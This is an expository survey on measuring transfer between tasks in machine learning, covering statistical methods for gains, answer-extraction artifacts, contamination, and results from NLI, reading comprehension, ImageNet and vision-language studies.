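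Choosing the ceiling also takes judgement. Sachdeva and colleagues set it at 100% by default, which would reduce the factor to 0.30 for the rise from 90% to 93%. A ceiling of 100% would overstate the room for improvement on picture questions where people agree with each other only 83% of the time.

Relative gains exaggerate changes on targets where the starting model did badly, while the Perfection Gap Factor exaggerates changes on targets where it did well. The factor works better than the index on Huan and colleagues' four benchmarks of other reasoning, because the starting model didn't score near the top on any of them. With a ceiling of 100%, the factor averages 0.27 for the RL model, 0.18 for SFT with thinking and 0.16 for SFT without. Leaving out ACPBench still lowers these averages a lot, to 0.15, 0.03 and −0.01.

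To summarise a whole row of the matrix, Sachdeva and colleagues take the gains and losses separately, so that they can't cancel. For the gains, they use

positive transferability = (1 − e^(−p/N)) × average factor over the targets that improved

where N is the number of target tasks and p the number that improved. The term in brackets rewards breadth. With twelve targets, a source task that raises all of them by a factor of 0.1 gets 0.063, while one that raises a single target by 0.6 gets 0.048. Whether breadth should count for this much depends on the claim. Someone who predicted improvement only on tasks that involve counting should look at those cells of the matrix and not at a summary of the row.

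### How much of a gain could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error indicates how different. For a score p, written as a fraction, on N independent questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a model's measured score, and usually contains the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the standard error is 4 points at a score of 50%. If a tester treats two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even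 with a few thousand questions, a difference of 2 points is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons.

Fortunately, the scores in a transfer test aren't independent, because the starting model and the trained model answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing them question by question. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula. For each question, the tester subtracts the starting model's mark from the trained model's mark to get a difference d, and then computes

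standard error of the gain = standard deviation of d ÷ √N

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the starting model gets 600 right and the trained model 630, a gain of 3 percentage points. The trained model gets 80 questions right that the starting model got wrong, but fails 50 that the starting model got right. The per-question difference in score, d, has a standard deviation of 0.36, so the standard error of the gain is 1.1 points and the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the tester treated the two models' scores as independent, the interval would run from −1.3 to 7.3 points, and the tester could not rule out that nothing had transferred.

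A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. Wang separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. With K answers to each question,

(standard error)² = (data variance + prediction variance ÷ K) ÷ N

Averaging over repeated answers reduces the second term, the prediction noise, but not the first. When Wang compared models question by question, prediction noise was usually the larger term, so repetition is often worth the extra computation. On HumanEval, comparing models question by question and averaging over many answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped even more when comparing two training runs that began from the same model, which is close to the situation in a transfer test.

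The tester has to average the answers to each question and treat that average as one observation. Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent results, and *evalci* reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those calculated as if they were. Variation between repeated runs is also only part of the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues ran each test ten times and report narrow intervals, but those runs all used the same questions.

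None of this accounts for variation between training runs. If a developer repeats the fine-tuning with another random order of examples, the new model may transfer better or worse. Wang found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes such choices, sometimes makes models differ by more than sampling noise would explain. A confidence interval for one trained model applies only to that model, so a tester who wants to make a claim about a kind of training needs several training runs, such as Sachdeva and colleagues' four per task.

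In a large matrix, some cells will also appear to show transfer by chance. With 13 tasks there are 156 cells outside the diagonal, and if nothing transferred, about eight of them would be significant at the 5% level. Predicting the results for particular cells beforehand protects against picking out those eight.

### Targets that cannot show an improvement

A target task can show losses but not gains if the starting model already scores close to the maximum. A task can also be so hard that the model fails nearly every question before and after training, even if it has learned something useful. In both cases, the lack of a measured gain is not evidence against transfer.

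The starting score alone doesn't always show whether a model has room to improve. Chen and colleagues' smaller model, with 3 billion weights, started at 62.2% on MATH, almost 38 points below a perfect score, but RL on the test problems themselves raised it to only 64.6%. A tester who trained it on another task with the same method could hardly have expected a visible gain on MATH, whatever the model had learned.

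A useful check is to train a copy of the starting model directly on the target task. If its score doesn't move, the target isn't much use for measuring transfer from that kind of training. If direct training raises the score by 20 points and the source training raises it by 5, the tester can report that the source training produced a quarter of the gain from direct training. Many readers will find that easier to interpret than a share of the distance to a perfect score.

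### Answers that the scoring program fails to read

A score can also change because a model writes its answers differently. Testers usually use a program called an answer extractor to find the answer in a model's text. A starting model that reasons correctly but doesn't put its answer in the expected place gets no marks. If training teaches it to put the answer there, its score rises even if it solves no more problems than before. This counts as transfer in the literal sense of a changed score, but it isn't evidence that training taught the capability.

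Errors in extracting answers can change scores by a large amount. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a starting model scored 0 out of 200, mostly because it left out the answer line that the extractor required. Spot-checks of its text found correct reasoning and answers. The extractor in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) took the last option mentioned, so it misgraded models that stated their answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. This gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

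Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the apparent transfer from RL on mathematics comes about in this way. Such training teaches models to put the final answer in a box, a piece of typesetting code common in mathematics datasets. Lyu gave released models and their starting models multiple-choice questions on other subjects and scored the same outputs twice, first with extractors from public code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside a box. The difference between the two gains is the format gain:

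format gain = gain with the public extractor − gain with the extractor that reads both forms

On a set of school science questions, one model gained 30.6 points when scored with an extractor that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with Lyu's extractor. The difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the total gain, came from format. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights, switching to Lyu's extractor reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of it. When language models read the answers instead of Lyu's program, the share was 77%.

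These numbers don't apply to every published result. Nearly all of the false gain came from extractors that look in the box first, which Lyu chose for these benchmarks. For a pair of models with 32 billion weights, where the starting model already used the box when asked, the false share was only about 2%. Still, on the same outputs for the school science questions, one public extractor gives a gain of 30.6 points, another a gain of 1.0 and a third a loss of 1.8, so readers can't interpret a gain without knowing which extractor the tester used.

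Huan and colleagues' results may have the same problem. They ran ACPBench as a multiple-choice test, and the starting model scored 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Presumably many of its answers were unreadable or missing. All three trained models scored between 65% and 69%, including the one that had learned little mathematics, which looks more like learning to state an answer than learning to plan. Unreadable or missing answers can also make a score fall after training. On HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about whether a text contains invented facts, the model trained with thinking scored 2.3%, far below what guessing would give. Reading a few dozen of the outputs would probably settle both cases.

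Testers can avoid most of these errors by stating the required format in the prompt, giving the starting model a few examples of it, and scoring all outputs with a second extractor or a language model that reads the whole answer.

### What to report

- The claim and the predicted result for each target task, with the date on which the tester wrote them down.
- The starting model, the training data and method, and a check for target material in the training data.
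- The design, including what any control model trained on instead of the source task.
- Scores before and after training on the source and on every target, with the number of questions. An index or average can accompany these scores but not replace them.
- The confidence interval of each gain, calculated question by question, with the number of answers per question and the number of training runs.
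- The ceiling assumed for each target, and how far direct training on the target raises the score.
- The prompt, the answer extractor, the share of each model's outputs in which it found an answer, and the gain according to a second extractor.

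## Language understanding: inference and question answering

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how a second sentence relates to a first. If the first is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be either (neutral). Several groups have built datasets for this task, so researchers can change the dataset while keeping the task the same. Most experiments that do this date from 2018 to 2020 and use models that are long out of date, but they are still unusually clear because the researchers knew which datasets each model had learned the task from.

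### A new dataset for the same task

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI or on both. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, whose first sentences are image captions. MultiNLI has about 393,000, whose first sentences come from several kinds of written and spoken English. For both datasets, paid workers wrote the second sentences under nearly the same instructions. They also tested the models on SICK, whose builders automatically constructed its 9,840 sentence pairs about pictures and videos.

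When the test pairs came from a different dataset, accuracy fell by 24.9 percentage points on average. The best of the six models was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which had learned general English before its training on inference. Its results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Score (%) | Points below its score on the training dataset | Points below a BERT trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
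| MultiNLI | SNLI | 80.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 75.5 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 55.0 | 29.0 | not tested |
| SNLI | SICK | 56.9 | 33.5 | not tested |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the drops in the fourth column and conclude from them that training on many kinds of text helps. But SNLI is easier than MultiNLI, so a model's score drops less when it moves from MultiNLI to SNLI than it would on an equally hard test, and drops more when it moves the other way. The last column, computed from their scores, avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same test. By that measure, BERT lost slightly less going from SNLI to MultiNLI than in the other direction, and so did the other five models.

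Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, so much of what BERT learned from one of these two datasets was useful on the other. But on SICK, where about 57% of the pairs are neutral, BERT did no better than a program that always answered "neutral" would have.

### Whether SICK is really the same task

One defense of the models is that SICK defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI does, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis remark. In one SICK pair, a young child is running over fallen leaves and a young child is lying on a gravel road. SICK labels the pair neutral, presumably because there could be two children. BERT labeled it a contradiction, which is correct under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. In such cases the datasets' labeling conventions differ, and the model has applied the one it was trained on.

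If this were the main problem, most of the errors should be neutral pairs that the models labelled as contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print a random selection of errors by two of the models, including 19 on SICK that show both the correct label and the model's. Only six of those 19 are neutral pairs labelled as contradictions. BERT also labelled "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral, and failed to recognise that a tan dog is a dog with a tan coat. Those answers are wrong under any reasonable definition of contradiction. Nineteen errors are too few to estimate the share precisely, but the reply seems to explain only a minority of them.

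*Improving Generalization by Incorporating Coverage in Natural Language Inference* (Moosavi, Utama and colleagues, 2019) notes that the datasets also differ in their neutral pairs. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the second sentence of a neutral pair usually has little to do with the first. In SICK, neutral pairs share many words, as when one sentence describes a woman taking eggs out of a bowl and the other a woman cracking eggs into a bowl. A model that has learned to answer "neutral" when the sentences have little in common will misclassify such pairs. Moosavi and colleagues gave two models extra information about how well the first sentence covers each word of the second. On a set of SNLI sentences with single words changed, this raised one model's score from 41.8% to 78.7%. On SICK it added only about one point, so the lack of this information was not the models' main problem there.

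Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested models trained on SNLI on 14 other test sets to avoid depending on one dataset's conventions, and reported the results in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*. Some of these test sets only distinguish entailment from everything else. For those, the researchers merged the models' scores for "neutral" and "contradiction", which removes the disputed boundary. BERT scored 90.6% on SNLI and averaged 62.2% on the other sets, where always giving the most common answer would average 47.1%. Part of that fall must again be due to harder material, because several of the 14 began as other tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Still, the models had trouble with inference datasets other than SICK.

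### Shortcuts in the second sentence

The way workers wrote the second sentences produced many shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. The classifier had no first sentence to infer from, but it scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

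The classifier could do this because workers wrote in predictable ways. To write a sentence that followed from a caption, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". To contradict the caption, they used words like "nobody", or "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. For neutral sentences, they invented a reason or a purpose. This made the sentences longer, and about half of the SNLI sentences with twelve or more words are neutral. The instructions for SNLI may have suggested some of these habits. The example about dogs at the start of this section comes from those instructions, and it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick").

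Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the shortcuts, and the gap supports this. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, on questions where the clues in the second sentence tend to point to a wrong answer, so the models must also have been comparing the sentences in some way.

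Deleting the easy questions doesn't solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain only in entailed and neutral sentences, and a model can learn that pattern instead. Other datasets have similar faults. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a model shown only the second sentence of each pair did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer on six of ten inference datasets.

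These shortcuts mostly stop working on other datasets. In the comparison by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, a classifier trained on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair scored 66.9% on SNLI but 45.8% on the 14 other datasets, slightly less than it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. A much simpler program using 19 hand-made measures, such as how many words the sentences share, scored 54.0% on SNLI and 53.2% on the others. Three neural networks outscored this program on SNLI, two of them by about 30 points, but scored lower than it did on the other datasets.

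However, new datasets may have the same shortcuts as old ones. Language models now write many datasets, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also score well on inference data from three of these models, including GPT-4, using only the second sentence of each pair. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI. Datasets written by different language models may therefore share shortcuts, and good performance on two of them would be weak evidence of transfer.

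### From inference to question answering and checking summaries

In principle, a model that can do inference could also answer questions about a passage. A program turns each possible answer into a statement, and the model picks the statement that follows most clearly from the passage. The model could check a summary the same way, since everything in an accurate summary follows from the original article.

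*Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the inference dataset MultiNLI, then tested it on four sets of multiple-choice questions about passages. It scored 44% where guessing gives 25%, 61% where guessing gives 50%, and 68% and 38% where guessing gives 33%. Models trained on the question sets, rewritten as inference problems, scored between 81% and 84%. Training on MultiNLI therefore helped a little on most sets, but far less than training on the questions directly.

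In tests on summaries, the skill learned from inference training carried over to single sentences, but the model couldn't apply it to hundreds of words at once. When the model only had to judge whether one sentence of an article supported one sentence of a summary, the training raised its success rate from 56.0% to 81.8%. When it had to rank whole summaries against whole articles, the rate was 50.5% before the training and 49.5% after. Splitting the text into single sentences and combining the judgements raised the rate on whole summaries to 66.4%.

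Mishra and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI model's poor results to the length of the text. The first part of a MultiNLI pair averages 22 words, while the passages in the question sets average 75 to 271 and the articles average more than 500. A model trained on RACE, a question set with long passages, did much better on summaries (75.7%) and scored between 74% and 84% on the other three question sets. But length can't be the whole explanation. The MultiNLI model did worst, relative to guessing, on CosmosQA, which has the shortest passages and whose questions require common sense about causes and effects. RACE also has more questions than the other three sets, and they cover a wider range of skills. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to lengthen the passages and keep the questions the same.

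### Reading comprehension on other question sets

In reading-comprehension datasets, the model answers each question by copying words from a text. The best known, SQuAD, consists of questions that workers wrote while looking at paragraphs from Wikipedia. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on four other datasets without further training. They trained another copy on all the datasets together. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.

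| Question set | Trained on SQuAD only | Trained on all the sets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| QuAC (a student's questions in a dialogue) | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL (who did what in a sentence) | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QA-ZRE (facts about people and things) | 55.3 | 88.2 |

Yogatama and colleagues say that these models had learned a dataset and not a task. The second column shows that this was truer of some datasets than others. The SQuAD model scored 30 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, but only 4 points lower than the model trained on QuAC, so nearly all of the drop was due to QuAC being hard. On TriviaQA and QA-ZRE, it scored more than 30 points lower than the models trained on those datasets, so training on SQuAD had left out a lot that a model of this size could learn.

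*MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) compared ten reading-comprehension datasets, using the same number of training examples from each of the large ones. Even with the best source dataset, a model with no training on the target dataset scored on average 31.5% lower, in relative terms, than one trained on it. Transfer was best between datasets with similar questions and texts, such as two collections of quiz questions with web snippets. One comparison kept the questions the same and changed only the texts. A model trained with Wikipedia articles answered 48.4% of the questions correctly from web snippets, while a model trained with snippets answered 60.7%.

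The results are different when the model may also train on the target. Talmor and Berant gave BERT up to 15,000 target examples, either directly or after training on another question set. The earlier training helped on 10 of 11 targets, by an average of 7%. It also reduced the share of target examples a model needed to come within 5% of its final performance, from 86% to about 49%. The exception was WikiHop, whose questions are artificial combinations of a name and a relation. Models trained on other sets scored at most 12.6% on it before training on WikiHop examples and about 50% afterward, while a model with no earlier reading-comprehension training reached 52.9% from the same examples.

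### Training on another task before the target

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) used the same design with less similar tasks in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*. They trained BERT on a large dataset, then on each of the small tasks in GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks. Training on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, before RTE, an inference task with only 2,500 examples, raised the RTE score from 70.0% to 83.4%. These scores are the best of 20 runs, chosen using the same questions on which the scores were measured, but the gain was still 10 points on a separate test set. The same training lowered the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical from 62.1 to 59.8. The large gain was on another dataset for the same task, and the training harmed a skill that inference doesn't exercise.

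The effect also depended on the starting model. Phang and colleagues created a task in which models had to distinguish real sentences from ones with swapped words. Training on this task lowered BERT's average GLUE score by 3.4 points but raised the score of ELMo, an older and weaker model, by 3.1 points.

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test of which tasks help, in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*. They trained RoBERTa on one of 11 tasks and then on one of 10 target tasks, ran every combination three times, and compared the scores with training on the target task alone.

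| First task | Average change on the ten targets, in points |
|---|---|
| CosmosQA (common-sense questions about blog posts) | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions without a text) | +1.9 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | +0.7 |
| SciTail (inference from school science) | +0.2 |
| SST-2 (whether a film review is favourable) | −0.4 |
| QA-SRL (who did what, for verbs) | −1.3 |
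| QAMR (questions about the words of a sentence) | −1.8 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA (common-sense questions about people) | −7.9 |
| CCG (labelling each word's grammatical role) | −9.9 |

Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring complex reasoning are the best preparation. The tasks at the top of the table fit that conclusion, but SocialIQA doesn't. It was one of the most harmful, although a shared capability should have placed it near CosmosQA, which also requires common sense. The amount of data doesn't explain the results either, since QQP and MultiNLI are about equally large but had different effects.

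Two other effects also influence these averages. In some runs, the model never did better than guessing on the target task, and training on QQP or SocialIQA first made such failures more frequent. A few failed runs can lower an average substantially even if the model learned nothing false about the target task. The model may also have forgotten earlier skills. Target scores correlated with scores on detecting altered sentences, a task close to RoBERTa's original training on plain text. Yogatama and colleagues observed forgetting directly when they trained a SQuAD model on inference or quiz questions and its SQuAD performance quickly fell.

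*Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports more optimistic results. The study paired 33 tasks, training a model on a source task before a target task. The best source of the same general type improved results on the target by an average of 5.4%, in relative terms, when the model had all the target data, and by 47.0% when it had 1,000 examples. Some of the useful pairs were strange. For instance, training on part-of-speech labelling greatly improved results on DROP, a set of questions that involve quantities. But the averages include only the best source for each target, which researchers can identify only after trying them all, so they don't show how much a source picked beforehand would help. Picking the highest of ten or so results also favours lucky ones, though Vu and colleagues reduced this effect for the small target sets by averaging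 20 runs.

The large gains with little data have at least two possible explanations. The earlier training may have taught the model something about language that the target task requires, or it may only have made the model easier to train. Phang and colleagues found that fewer runs failed after the earlier training, which supports the second explanation for part of the gain. A control with unrelated earlier training would help separate them.

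### The same tests with general models

Current models may have trained on SNLI, SICK and dozens of similar datasets, so they could score high on all of them without any transfer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2025) tested six general models on five inference datasets and found that the models could still improve on some of them. Newer models probably do better on those. Outsiders seldom know what current models trained on, so they can't rerun the 2018 experiment in its original form.

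When such a model scores lower on a new test, contamination may have inflated its old score, or it may have a real skill that doesn't extend to the new test. School arithmetic is convenient for telling these two explanations apart, because researchers can write as many new problems as they like and the answers don't depend on convention.

Testing for contamination requires new questions that otherwise match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of new human-written problems matched to GSM8K in difficulty and number of steps. Some model families scored lower on the new problems, by around 10 points in the worst cases. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, as one would expect from contamination. The leading models of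 the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so recall had raised some scores but didn't account for most of the ability.

To look for failed transfer, researchers have to change what a problem requires. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this in stages, first turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on these versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The models may have memorized the original problems, or the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% also has a standard error of 4 points, so the smaller drops are weak evidence of any real decline.

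The researchers then added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Scores fell by up to 65%, often because the model subtracted the irrelevant number, such as the five kiwis. Contamination doesn't explain this well when the same model can solve the rewritten problem without the clause. More likely, the model had learned to use every number it was given, which works on nearly all school problems.

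Models trained to reason at length have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways, one that keeps the original method of solution usable and one that doesn't. On the second kind, OpenAI's o1-mini's score fell by about 16% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by about 13%. Part of the drop is because the new problems are harder, but the researchers also found models applying the old method where it no longer worked. This is consistent with the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the gains from RL shrank as the test problems became less similar to the training problems.

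Measuring gains against the starting model removes some of the effect of contamination, but not all of it, since test questions seen before the training raise both scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of problems from MATH500, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It never did so on problems published after its release. RL with random rewards could raise Qwen's score on MATH500, but only correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Training can bring out answers a model had already memorised, which looks like a gain in skill unless the tester also uses problems newer than the model.

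## Vision: ImageNet and single visual tasks

Models that learned inference or question answering from one dataset did worse on another. Computer vision researchers have tested for the same problem on a wider range of images, from satellite images to images of skin lesions. For about a decade, they measured progress mainly on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, classifies about 57% of the test photographs correctly. By 2022, some networks scored above 85%.

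### ImageNet accuracy and pictures from outside the web

Few people need a program that sorts web photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. People usually train a network on ImageNet and then retrain it on the pictures they care about. If progress on ImageNet carries over, a network with a higher ImageNet score should also do better on the new pictures after retraining. Comparing networks this way shows whether further improvement on ImageNet helps with other pictures, but not whether ImageNet training helps at all, because every network receives it.

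Kornblith and colleagues (2019) made this comparison on 12 datasets and found that ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the target datasets well. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) showed how much this result depended on the choice of datasets. They found that the 12 datasets covered different subjects, such as food, birds and cars, but all consisted of pictures collected from the web, as ImageNet does. So they chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for a practical purpose. They retrained 19 networks with ImageNet scores between 57% and 83% on each dataset, tuning the training settings for every network.

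The table gives the slope for networks that score above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points a network gains on the target for each additional point on ImageNet.

| Dataset | What the network has to tell apart | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | 28 classes of protein pattern in microscope images of cells | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 15 kinds of animal, photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 |
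| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Melanomas and other skin lesions | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | 5 conditions of a cassava leaf | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | 5 grades of eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | 10 kinds of land in satellite images | 0.00 |

At a slope of 0.05, a network that scores 10 points higher on ImageNet scores half a point higher on the target. Across all 19 networks, a better ImageNet score went with a better target score, but above 70% on ImageNet the relation almost disappears on four of the six datasets. The correlations above 70% are also low, between 0.05 and 0.44, but they would prove little by themselves because a correlation weakens when the range of scores is narrower. A slope doesn't shrink for that reason, so it is the better evidence here.

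A flat line can also mean that the target has no room for improvement. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which a mediocre network already scores 99%. To rule out such a ceiling, they took four of their datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. The winning entries show what score is possible when many teams compete. If the winners score well above the best ImageNet networks, those networks stopped improving before they reached the limit.

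For the diabetic eye images, the score measures agreement with the clinicians' grades, and 1 is perfect agreement. The winning entry reached 0.936, but it combined several models and used 88,702 additional images, so a single network might not do as well. Fang and colleagues also raised the score of their own networks by 0.03 just by varying the colours and angles of the training pictures more strongly. At a slope of 0.01, a network would need to improve by hundreds of points on ImageNet to gain as much, which is impossible because the scale ends at 100. With larger pictures and extra data as well, ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Scores on this task could therefore still improve, but not by using a network that does better on ImageNet. EuroSAT did not come from a competition, so its flat line could still mean that scores are already near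 their maximum.

Similarity to ImageNet doesn't easily explain both of the steeper slopes. ImageNet contains many animals, so it isn't surprising that better networks do better on camera-trap pictures. But the steepest slope is for microscope images of cells, which look less like web photographs than leaves do, so whether a dataset came from the web can't be the whole explanation.

Networks with higher ImageNet scores were still better at ImageNet's own task. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing networks on it without retraining them. The networks scored 11 to 14 points lower than on the old test set, but those that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. So the rising scores weren't simply due to researchers adjusting their networks to one set of test pictures. Fang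 and colleagues changed both the task and the kind of picture, and retrained every network on the target dataset, which may have let the weaker ones catch up.

Some of what carries over seems to be in the trained weights rather than the network's design. Fang and colleagues cite Tuggener and colleagues (2021), who compared 500 network designs. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on other tasks poorly when the networks were trained on those tasks from scratch, and better when they started from their ImageNet weights.

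These networks are old, but the results still matter to anyone who chooses a model by its position on a leaderboard. The leaderboard may rank models correctly on new pictures of the same kind and still be almost no help in predicting which will be best at grading eye disease. Counting targets can also mislead. Kornblith's 12 targets shared a source with each other and with the benchmark, so they were not 12 separate confirmations.

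### Training on one visual task before another

In *Taskonomy* (2018), Zamir and colleagues tested transfer between 24 tasks on the same collection of indoor pictures. In *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022), Chen, Garcia and colleagues tested transfer between 12 tasks that combine pictures with language. These tasks fell into four groups: answering questions about a picture, finding the picture that fits a caption, finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes, and judging whether a sentence is true of a picture. For each of the 132 ordered pairs of tasks, they compared a model trained on the first task and then the second with one trained only on the second.

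Some sources helped. Learning to match pictures with captions from COCO, a large photograph collection, raised the score on NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two pictures, from 72.8% to 75.3%. Other sources did harm, especially GQA, a set of questions about pictures. GQA was the most harmful source for every phrase-finding task and for another question set, Visual Genome QA, where the score fell from 33.7% to 33.0%. The most helpful source for Visual Genome QA was a phrase-finding task, although most researchers would group Visual Genome QA with GQA. A large dataset is not necessarily a useful source. The three question sets have the most training examples of the 12 tasks, but training on them tended to harm tasks outside their group.

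Many of these differences are too small to trust. When Chen and colleagues trained each model ten times, changing only the random seed, the best and worst runs differed by more than a point on 9 of the 12 tasks, and by 2.4 points on one of the caption tasks. They therefore ran every pair three times, but among the question sets the largest average change from any source was still only 0.9 points. The fall on Visual Genome QA is about one standard deviation between runs, while the rise on NLVR2 is five standard deviations and much harder to attribute to chance.

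The harm may also come from the order of training. Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019) trained a single model on the same 12 datasets together in *12-in-1*, so training on every task continued throughout. Compared with 12 separate models of the same design, it did better on 11 tasks and gained 2.05 points on average. The only loss was 1.1 points on COCO captions. Training on GQA first and then on another task may cause a model to forget some of its earlier general training, which is less likely when training alternates between tasks. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since some target tasks benefited more when training on the source task stopped early.

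Most of the gain from joint training came from training similar tasks together. When Lu and colleagues trained one model for each of the four groups of similar tasks, the average rose from 67.03 to 68.72. Training a single model on all four groups raised it only to 69.08.

Lu and colleagues also found that many of these datasets share photographs, a form of contamination that is easy to overlook. Every test picture for one phrase-finding task also appeared in the training or validation pictures of a question-answering task. A model that has learned from a question that the ball in a photograph is striped has an unfair advantage when it is tested on finding the striped ball. Lu and colleagues removed these pictures from training, which reduced the training data by about 11%. Anyone who tests transfer between visual tasks should check for shared pictures as well as shared questions.

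### Fine-tuning a general model on one task

A general vision-language model can attempt a target task without training on it. Sachdeva and colleagues used this in an experiment on 13 perception tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of things people can see almost at a glance. The experiment covered three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with four training runs per task.

Tasks that depend on simple properties of the image helped the others most on average. They include judging which of two points is closer to the camera, judging which of two points has the darker surface, and finding the same point in a second picture. These tasks also gained the most from training on others.

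Two other tasks show how hard it is to predict from a task's description whether training on it will help with others. In semantic correspondence, the model sees a point marked on an object and chooses, from four points in another picture, the one on the same part, such as the ear of a different cat. In functional correspondence, the model also chooses from four points in another picture, but the right one is the point that would serve the same use, such as a place to grip. Training on semantic correspondence helped other tasks more than the average training task did, at all three model sizes. Training on functional correspondence was unusually harmful to other tasks in the two smaller models, with 3 and 7 billion weights. The answer format can't explain the difference, because both tasks share it. The skill isn't necessarily the cause either, because the training pictures and the number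 of passes through them also differed.

The largest model, with 32 billion weights, showed more positive transfer than the smaller ones. Sachdeva and colleagues looked for groups of tasks in which training on any one improved all the others. The biggest such groups had three or four tasks in the smaller models and nine in the 32-billion model. Training on either counting or judging spatial relations made the 3-billion model worse at the other task but made the 32-billion model better at it. A developer who tests transfer on a small model to save money could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a large one.

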